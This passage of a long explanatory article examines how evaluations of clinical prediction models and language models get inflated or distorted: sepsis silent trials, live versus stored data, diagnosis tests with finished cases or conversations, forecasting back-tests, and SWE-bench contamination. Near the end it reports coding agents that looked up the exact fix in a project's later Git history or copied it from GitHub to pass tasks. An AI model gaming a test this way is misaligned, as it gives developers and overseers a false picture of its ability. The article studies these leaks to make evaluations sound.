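| Emory (Georgia) | 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 11 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The new version's drops of 0.01 to 0.03 are far smaller than the original model's drop of 0.15. The hospitals also ran the original silently on the same patients, and its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, so its higher scores can't simply come from easier patients. A sepsis model can evidently rank patients well without depending on clinicians' orders.

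Easier patients account for part of the difference from the earlier Michigan results. Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, while the new test also included emergency visits that ended within hours. Most people who go home the same day are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, and they have little time to trigger a false alarm. The AUROC was highest at the sites where patients had the fewest scores. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between sites mainly to sicker patients in Michigan and Oregon and to earlier cases of sepsis elsewhere. Those factors would produce the same pattern.

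Dutta and colleagues' results support this. They ran the new version silently for almost six months in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, covering 198,494 visits. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's method. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They still conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis.

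The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher when more of the patients have the outcome, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate cutoff. If the cutoff had only removed useful scores, this measure should have fallen too. It probably rose because the cutoff changed which patients were included in the evaluation, perhaps by leaving out many who never had a lactate test. The fall to 0.75 may then mostly reflect a comparison among sicker patients.

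### Patients and predictions that a test leaves out

The new version needs a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, to give reliable scores in the first hour. Epic therefore advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores if the result isn't available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at the four sites. At the threshold used for Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases. If we count the excluded 30% as missed, as they would be in practice, the figure falls to 42%.

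The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently for 31,951 visits to the Tufts hospitals near Boston, without retraining it on local patients. They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole visit for patients without sepsis. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

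The researchers then tested separately for each hour, starting two hours after admission, whether the highest score of the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value was 4%, down from 14.5%. Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after staff dismiss one. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later, useful alert.

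Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating the model once per patient makes it look better than it is, because the researcher picks the eight-hour window knowing when sepsis began. Short visits by patients without sepsis also leave little time for false alarms. At Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, using each patient's highest score probably made the model look worse. Evaluating every prediction is closer to what staff experience, but the result depends on the time limits that researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues, who also looked eight hours ahead, obtained an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions. Their model was trained on local patients, and they did not average separate results for each hour of the stay.

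None of these tests can show whether the model finds patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for infection counts as not having sepsis. An alert for such a patient would count as a false alarm even if the patient had sepsis.

An alert can come before a patient meets the definition of sepsis and still come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, though eight cases are too few to give a general figure. At Emory, the typical correct alert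 in the study by Wong and colleagues came 1.9 hours before the patient met the definition, and at MetroHealth 4.2 hours before.

### The performance gap and its two parts

The sepsis studies varied the cutoff but used only live scores. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested one model twice on the same Michigan patients, first with live data and later with stored records. The model predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals.

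The researchers trained the model on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Its 8,070 yes-or-no inputs covered the patient's history, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and locations in the hospital. The data came from a research warehouse, a database that receives processed copies of hospital records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too slow for daily predictions, so the researchers built a second data pipeline that delivered information within eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model used this pipeline to calculate each patient's risk daily, and the researchers hid the results from the care teams.

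Afterwards, they extracted the same year again from the warehouse, which by then held the settled records. This gave them three AUROCs:

| Year | Source of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse, rebuilt afterwards | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live pipeline | 0.767 |

Ötles and colleagues define the performance gap as the retrospective score minus the live score. The rebuilt year allows them to split it into two parts:

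- Performance gap = warehouse 2019–20 − live 2020–21 = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011
- Change over time = warehouse 2019–20 − warehouse 2020–21 = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Pipeline difference = warehouse 2020–21 − live 2020–21 = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The two parts add up to the whole gap because the rebuilt score is subtracted in one and added in the other. The first part covers changes in patients and care, such as those during the pandemic, and the second covers differences in the data for the same patients. Here the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year, but using the live data worsened its ranking by more than that improvement.

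The gap was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so the result is compatible with no drop. The pipeline difference was not statistically significant either. The live year had only 188 infections, too few to measure such a small difference precisely. The result still counts against the assumption that live use always brings a large drop, because even the upper end of the interval is well below the fall in the sepsis study. One reason may be that the researchers designed the live pipeline to supply the same kinds of input the model had learned from.

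The risk estimates changed more than the ranking. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.163 in the earlier year, 0.186 in the rebuilt year and 0.189 live. Change over time accounted for 0.023 of the 0.026 increase. A hospital that uses the size of the predicted risk would therefore have a different problem to fix from one that only ranks its patients.

### Where the two pipelines disagreed

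More than three quarters of the inputs differed between the live and rebuilt data on at least one patient-day, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many of these differences had little effect on the predictions. To find the ones that mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the rebuilt values and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the live year, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

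Replacing the medication history raised it to 0.787, the largest improvement. Replacing the drugs from the current stay raised it to 0.774, and no other group added more than 0.003. The medication history was not yet final, which is surprising for a record of earlier drugs. It covered the previous 90 days, and the most recent part had not yet reached the warehouse, so the live system had to fill that part in from other tables. The system also had to work out which earlier visits were hospital admissions, using a code that staff can change later.

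The gain of 0.018 could come from errors in how the live system combined its tables, which programmers could fix to recover the accuracy. It could also come from later corrections in the warehouse, in which case no live system could have had them in time and the retrospective score was too high. The swap shows which inputs to investigate but does not distinguish between these explanations. It may also exaggerate the importance of the group with the largest gain, because the researchers tried many groups on half a year of data.

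The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, mostly because of a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers. Live and rebuilt risks differed by 50 percentage points or more for only 46 patients, 41 of whom had been in hospital during many of the missing days. A test on the warehouse data would not have shown these failures. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, lists the reliable arrival of inputs, delays and the number of alerts among the things a silent trial should check.

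### Silent trials of other models

City of Hope, a cancer center in California, built a model to predict death within 90 days so that staff could discuss patients' wishes in time. Its AUROC was 0.82 on old records. The center ran it silently throughout 2020, with an AUROC of 0.86, then put it into use in February 2021. Over the next seven and a half months the AUROC was 0.85, although its inputs now came as a stream of messages instead of a daily extract from a data warehouse.

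The live scores were slightly higher than the retrospective one. The developers had left the last seven days of life out of the old records to avoid leakage. If the live predictions included those days, when death is easier to foresee, the live test was easier. The model also made a new prediction whenever certain laboratory results arrived, so patients who had frequent tests counted many times. The comparison shows that the model kept working after the data source changed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that change.

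Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model*, describe a mortality model that ran live for nine months in New York. They had set a threshold at which they expected 75% of flagged patients to die or enter hospice within 60 days. In live use, 50 of 77 (65%) did. With so few patients, chance could just about explain the shortfall.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a more recent silent trial of an AI system that reads clinical notes to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Over three months and 884 notes, the system did worse than it had on older notes. Its severity ratings matched those of human reviewers for 62% of the notes. The paper attributes the decline to changes in the patients and in how staff wrote their notes but, unlike Ötles and colleagues, does not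 separate these causes from differences in the data supply.

Researchers run and report silent trials so inconsistently, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also notes, that a typical gap between retrospective and live scores would be hard to calculate. Averaging the gaps would combine the effects of new patients, altered software, missing inputs and different ways of counting predictions. Rebuilding the live period from stored records, as researchers did at Michigan, takes little work once the trial is over and separates changes in the data from changes in the patients.

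## Medical tests of language models: complete case reports against cases that unfold

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis when someone describes a patient in ordinary words. Researchers usually test this ability with finished case reports. The writer of such a report already knows the diagnosis and chooses the findings that lead to it. At a patient's first visit, doctors have fewer findings and don't yet know which ones matter.

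### A finished case and a first visit

Many tests use medical licensing exam questions, which describe a patient in a paragraph and offer a few possible answers. Shreya Johri, a researcher who has studied these tests, said in a Harvard Medical School article that the format "assumes that all relevant information is presented clearly and concisely", and that medical terms and buzzwords often make the diagnosis easier. Other tests use longer reports of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

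*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the journal's cases from June 2025. A 63-year-old woman had been short of breath for two months, and her legs had swollen. She turned out to have Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissues. The table shows when a doctor could have learned each fact and whether it appears in the three-sentence summary that opens the test.

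| Fact | When a doctor could know it | In the opening summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness and swelling | First visit | Yes |
| Dry cough, thirst and passing a lot of urine | First visit, by asking | No |
| Signs of inflammation in the blood | After a blood test | No |
| Thickened tissue around the heart and large blood vessels | After CT and MRI scans a week apart | Yes |
| A mutation in the abnormal cells | After a biopsy | No |

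On the first day, a doctor would probably have suspected heart failure, a far more common cause of breathlessness and swollen legs. The scans suggest a short list of rare diseases instead. A model that reads the whole report has the scan and biopsy results from the start. Even the opening summary includes scan results that no one had at the first visit.

A model may score lower on a case that unfolds than on a finished report for three different reasons:

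- The findings do not exist yet. If nobody has done the scan, nobody can give the model its result.
- The model asks the wrong questions. The patient could have described the thirst, but the model never asked about it.
- The user communicates poorly. A patient may leave out a symptom, or may overlook the right answer when the model gives it.

Label leakage in tests of hospital models hides only the first of these problems, missing findings. A prognostic model receives a fixed set of inputs, so it doesn't ask questions, and patients don't have to describe their symptoms to it. Limiting a test to the information recorded by decision time would show how much the missing findings matter, but not whether a chatbot asks good questions or whether people understand its answers.

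### Models that have to ask

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, gave models two versions of the same hospital cases. They used MIMIC records of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis or an inflamed pancreas. In one version, the model received all the information needed for a diagnosis. In the other, it received only the history of the illness and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans.

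When three Llama 2 models had to request information instead of receiving the complete case, their accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, from 67.8% to 54.9% and from 65.1% to 53.9%. The patients were the same and their test results were on file, so most of this drop of 11 to 13 points probably came from how the models gathered information. One model often failed to request the pancreas enzyme test for patients with an inflamed pancreas, and it diagnosed only 44% of those patients correctly. Some of the drop may have come from trouble with the format, since the models often requested tools that did not exist.

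These models are now outdated. They often failed to identify whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed beside it. Even with all the information, they were 16 to 25 points less accurate than doctors on a sample of 80 patients.

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned 2,000 short case descriptions, mostly from licensing exams, into conversations. One language model played the patient and answered the tested model's questions in everyday language. They used this method, called CRAFT-MD, to test four older models. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of them, with and without four answers to choose from.

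| What GPT-4 received | Four choices | No choices |
|---|---|---|
| The full case description | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| The conversation, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's first message | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With four answer choices, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower when a conversation replaced the description. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph added no facts but raised the score by 4.2 points, so a small part of the loss came from having to combine facts scattered across many messages. The other 15.1 points were lost because the conversation never brought out some facts, or perhaps because of the change to everyday language. Without answer choices, rewriting the conversation made almost no difference.

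The reason those facts were missing is less clear. The researchers had told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, drugs and family history, but exam questions often also include examination findings and laboratory results, which a patient might not know. The 15.1-point drop therefore reflects both poor questions and the absence of findings that even a good interviewer might not have obtained from a patient. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, a later test with questions from neurosurgery board exams, supports this reading. It also reports that accuracy fell when cases were presented as conversations instead of descriptions, and that it improved when the models had structured access to clinical data.

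Asking questions was still much better than not asking. Without answer choices, GPT-4 was right twice as often after a conversation as after the patient's first message alone.

### A benchmark that sells test results

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a harder benchmark from 304 of the journal's cases. The model being tested starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order medical tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the complete report and discloses a finding only when asked for it. Each medical test adds its approximate American price to the bill, which discourages ordering every test.

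OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. The older GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% correctly, at $2,745. The researchers then built MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work. Using o3, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly at $7,184, or 79.9% at about $2,400.

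One case shows how much the choice of questions can matter when the same facts are available to both versions of o3. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel version asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitizer. The patient said yes, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

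Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases. This figure is a poor measure of how doctors perform in ordinary practice, because these were generalists facing rare diseases from every specialty, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines because the answers are online. The benchmark included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so it also can't measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose a disease in such people.

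The gatekeeper raises a problem closer to label leakage. In early trials, it answered "Not Available" when the model ordered a test that the report did not mention, which revealed that the real doctors had not needed it. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent plausible results, but it has access to the final diagnosis, so those results could hint at the answer.

In the case of the 63-year-old woman, MAI-DxO first proposed a different disease and ordered a blood test for it. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of MAI-DxO's list. MAI-DxO then wrote that hardening of the bones in both legs would strongly suggest this disease, and ordered X-rays. The gatekeeper invented X-rays showing that hardening, along with a microscopic description of the biopsy that was typical of the disease. The mutation was in the original report, so the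 system might well have reached the right answer without the invented results.

A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses for hints and for results offered too early, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. An invented result can pass that review and still be clearer than the real one would have been, because real tests are sometimes ambiguous or misleading. Nori and colleagues do not report how accurate the models would be without the invented results, so the size of this effect is unknown.

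They also did not give the models the same cases in complete form. The nearest comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the written presentations of 143 cases from the journal. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its first choice was right in 52%. The score of 78.6% for o3, which had to give a single answer, does not show that a case that unfolds is no harder than a complete one, because o3 is a newer model and could order the decisive test. The written presentations evidently stopped before that test, since the researchers also asked o1-preview which test to do next. A model that can order tests may end up with more information than one that reads a long report.

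### Members of the public and a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with users who had no medical training. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each written medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

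When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. After these conversations, fewer than 34.5% of the participants' own answers included one. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next.

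Participants had all the facts on their screens, so missing findings can't explain these losses. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the participant's first description was incomplete, though in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. Information was also lost between the conversation and the final answer, since about two thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition but only about one third of the final answers did. Participants had to choose among an average of 2.21 suggested conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right.

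The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. Tests like CRAFT-MD, where a program plays the patient, can therefore show whether a model asks useful questions, but they are a poor guide to how real users will behave.

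The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher scores on medical tests will help real users. Their participants were also healthy people acting from a script. Someone actually in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to.

### Newer models and cases in stages

Researchers can give a model the case one stage at a time, so that it doesn't have to ask for information. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models this way on 29 published cases. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the physical examination and laboratory results. They had to list possible diagnoses early, choose tests, and later give a final diagnosis and treatment plan. According to Fierce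 Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the evaluation ran from January to December 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

With all the information, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But all of them failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses in more than 80% of attempts, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an account from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. An earlier study that tested ChatGPT on cases from the same manual, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, found a similar pattern. ChatGPT was 76.9% accurate on the final diagnosis and scored lowest on the early list. Models have clearly improved at diagnosing complete cases since then.

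The difference between the two stages does not measure the effect of missing information, because the task changed as well. Naming one disease correctly is easier than drawing up a suitable list of several. A fair comparison would require the same kind of list at both stages, marked in the same way. The high score at the end also doesn't show that a model could have managed the case alone, since the researchers supplied the later findings even when it had failed earlier steps.

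Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, raises other problems in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026). The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would raise their scores. The lack of access to medical databases and other tools could have lowered the scores. Medical students marked the answers, so the scores are somewhat subjective.

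Developers have since released newer models, but these may still have difficulty using findings that arrive in stages. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), a paper on emergency triage, argues that models keep relying on the patient's first complaint when later evidence should change their assessment.

### Emergency records at three moments

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the information. They took the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston and asked OpenAI's o1 to list up to five possible diagnoses at three moments: the first assessment by a nurse, the assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two experienced hospital doctors made their own lists from the same text. Two others marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table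 shows how often a list included the final diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Information from | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| The emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model asked no questions and no patient typed anything, so this is the clearest measurement of how missing findings affect a language model's score. Testing o1 only on the admission records would have overestimated its accuracy at the nurse's assessment by 14.5 points. It would also have underestimated o1's lead over the two doctors, who lost more accuracy than o1 did when they had less information. o1 led them by 3 and 12 points at admission, and by 12 and 17 points with only the nurse's notes.

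Some of the improvement between the stages came from other people's opinions. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the entries the model received. The nurse's notes included vital signs, the main complaint and a presumptive diagnosis. The later notes included the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. These entries meet the timing rule, but like an antibiotic order, they reveal what the staff already suspect. The researchers did not repeat the test without these entries.

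The emergency doctor's notes came from the end of the visit, so the 72.4% reflects how o1 performed with information available after that doctor had finished, not when the doctor first met the patient. The study also included only patients who were later admitted to general medicine or intensive care, which nobody could have known for certain when the nurse saw them. The result may not apply to people who go home the same day.

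Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The records were real and contained only what the staff had written by each stage, so the result is much stronger evidence than a score on exam questions. But no one used the answers to treat a patient, and the paper calls the experiment a proof of concept. The first decision in an emergency department is usually how urgently a patient needs care, and a correct list of diagnoses doesn't determine that. The doctors whose diagnoses were compared with o1's also couldn't see or hear the patients, which they can do at work.

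### Patients before an appointment

A model can also do well when it has to collect the information from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients described their problems to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE had to form its list of possible diagnoses from what they told it.

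Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses in the patients' records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and it was among the top three in 75%. Reviewers who did not know which lists were AMIE's rated them about as highly as those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners, who had the advantage of seeing the patient afterwards. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

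The clinicians had received the chat and AMIE's list before the appointment, so some of the final diagnoses may have followed its suggestions. In a silent trial, the clinicians would not have seen the chat or the list. The cases were also easier than those in an emergency department. Each patient had a single complaint that staff had already judged was not an emergency, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. A doctor watched every chat and was ready to stop it, but never needed to.

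The 90% score is best compared with the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues found for conditions mentioned in a chat, because both measure what the model said, not what the patient understood. AMIE's design may explain part of the difference. It leads the interview, chooses each question based on the information still missing, and summarizes the patient's account for the patient to correct. Bean's participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. The two studies also used different models, patients and marking methods, so only a trial that assigned the same kind of patient to either style of interview could show how much the questions helped.

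## Forecasting, coding and error detection: information present only in the test

Language models also forecast world events, repair software and check the answers of other models. Researchers often test these abilities on past cases, so the test material may contain the outcome, as a finished hospital record does.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

In a forecasting test, a model gives the probability of an event, such as an election victory, and researchers compare the answer with what happened. The most reliable method is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take months or years, so researchers usually run a back-test. They pick a past date, try to limit the model to what anyone could have known by then, and ask about later events whose outcomes are now known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe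 how later facts get into back-tests through the choice of questions, the search results and the model's training.

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher writing a test in 2025 could include the question only because she had already died. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can answer "no" without considering her age or health. Paleka and colleagues examined two sets of questions from earlier research and found that answers could be inferred in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and at least 10% in the other.

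When researchers write questions from old news reports, the questions themselves can hint that the answer is yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set correctly.

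Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers restrict the results by date. A page's date is no more reliable than a chart time in a hospital record, because publishers update pages without changing the date. One search limited to pages from January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

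The ranking of search results can also reveal information from after the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, results about US politics appeared prominently, although the date had no strong connection with politics until the events at the US Capitol in 2021. They suspect that the search engine used later information to rank the old pages. If so, even a perfect date filter would not solve the problem, because the ranking could reflect later events even if every page was old.

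Financial data, like insurance claims, can change after the fact. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. Anyone who tests a trading strategy on those databases is using numbers that investors did not have at the time.

A model's training data may include information from after its stated cutoff date, which developers publish as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

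Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, and only events from after the model's release or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. For searches, they suggest sources with reliable dates and older or simpler ranking methods, although these methods may find pages that are less useful. Filtering out pages that mention later events is imperfect because the original version of a page may have pointed to the wrong outcome, and filtering it out removes a misleading clue that the model would have found at the time.

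They did not measure how much these leaks improved scores, and they acknowledge they can't prove that any published result would fall without the leaks. The giveaway questions alone may have a modest effect. If a forecaster had a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and a perfect 0 on giveaways, its score on a set with 10% giveaways would be 0.18. Leaks through search could matter more because they can affect any question.

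Tests on open questions avoid all of this because the outcomes do not exist yet. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench, which is one such test. But a model can look up the current prediction-market forecast and repeat it. This is fair, since a real user could do the same, but it makes a claim that the model "matches human forecasters" circular. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a model improves on the market's forecast.

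Open questions can also be a poor sample of what people want to know. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions in one tabulation came from a single database of armed conflicts. Many outcomes in the same year may also depend on one event, such as a US presidential election, so a model that treats one result of that event as certain can rank first by luck.

### Repairing software with the repair within reach

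*SWE-bench* (2023) turned real bug reports into a test for language models. A typical task gives the model a 140-word description of a problem and a program of almost 1,900 files. The model has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and hidden tests check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced longer tasks and, according to the paper, "strict contamination prevention". At first, the best models solved about 23% of these tasks.

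Except for a private part of SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks in these tests come from public software projects whose programmers have already fixed the problem. The model can get the fix from the task description, the code's version history, or the internet.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and found 22 whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the hidden tests. One task's instructions identified the exact block of code to change. The repaired version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. Such leaks are hard to judge, and the engineers who reviewed the tasks rejected 26 other suspected cases.

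The risk is greatest when the person writing the description already has the fix, like a doctor who writes a case report knowing the diagnosis. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a larger collection of tasks, generated some descriptions from the patches. In a sample of 509 descriptions, 23% leaked some information, but only 2.4% contained the explicit solution. A fix that a user suggested in the original bug report is different, because a programmer working from that report would also have it.

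The stored history caused more trouble. Programmers keep old versions of their code in a system called Git. The test is supposed to show the project as it was just before the fix, but the public SWE-Bench Pro files also contained later versions, so an agent (a model that can run commands) could display the fix with a single command. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested models on the public files and on copies without the later history. The table shows the share of tasks some of these models solved.

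| Model | With later history | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

Studies of hospital models mostly lack this kind of paired comparison. The same models attempted the same tasks without retraining, and only the later information was removed. Without the later history, Qwen3-Coder Next fell from slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 to below the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 45.8% of the tasks. The smallest differences are within the normal variation between runs. The leak mattered only for models that tended to look through a project's history, so no single correction would make the old scores comparable.

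GPT-5.4 displayed the exact fix and then solved the task in 5.3% of cases, but its score fell by only 3.3 points when the later history was unavailable, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 was confirmed to have done the same in 4.7% of cases, but its score fell by more than 4.7 points, perhaps because other commands can reveal a fix without displaying that exact version.

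Internet access had a similar effect. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model solved 351 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, almost half, with fixes copied from the website GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those 351, so the copying seems to have added only about 16 percentage points to its score. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

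In the repaired version, agents can't reach the internet or the later history, and each patch is checked in a fresh copy of the project. Yet Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, while Gupta and colleagues measured 79.5% for it on the original 731. Dan and colleagues had removed 89 faulty tasks, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the model would have solved 87% of the original 731 even if it had failed all 89. The two teams also used different software to run the model.

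Another reason for the increase is that the original test often left out information the model needed. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One task required the program to report an app as "Sample", but a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". A model could fail such a task with a good patch. This fault affected more than six times as many tasks as leaks in the instructions did, so removing only the leaks would have left many scores too low.

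By late 2026, the older versions had lost much of their credibility. In February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on that test, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The repaired version appeared in October, but the best models solve nearly all of it, and Dan and colleagues say that small differences in their scores do not reflect differences in ability. Scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks still separate weaker systems, ranging from 52.9% to 98.0%.

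Developers now remove later history from training tasks too, so that a model isn't rewarded for copying. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this precaution. An agent that remembers earlier tasks needs a similar limit. *SWE-Exp* (2025) lets its agent reuse experience from the same project only if that experience predates the current bug report.

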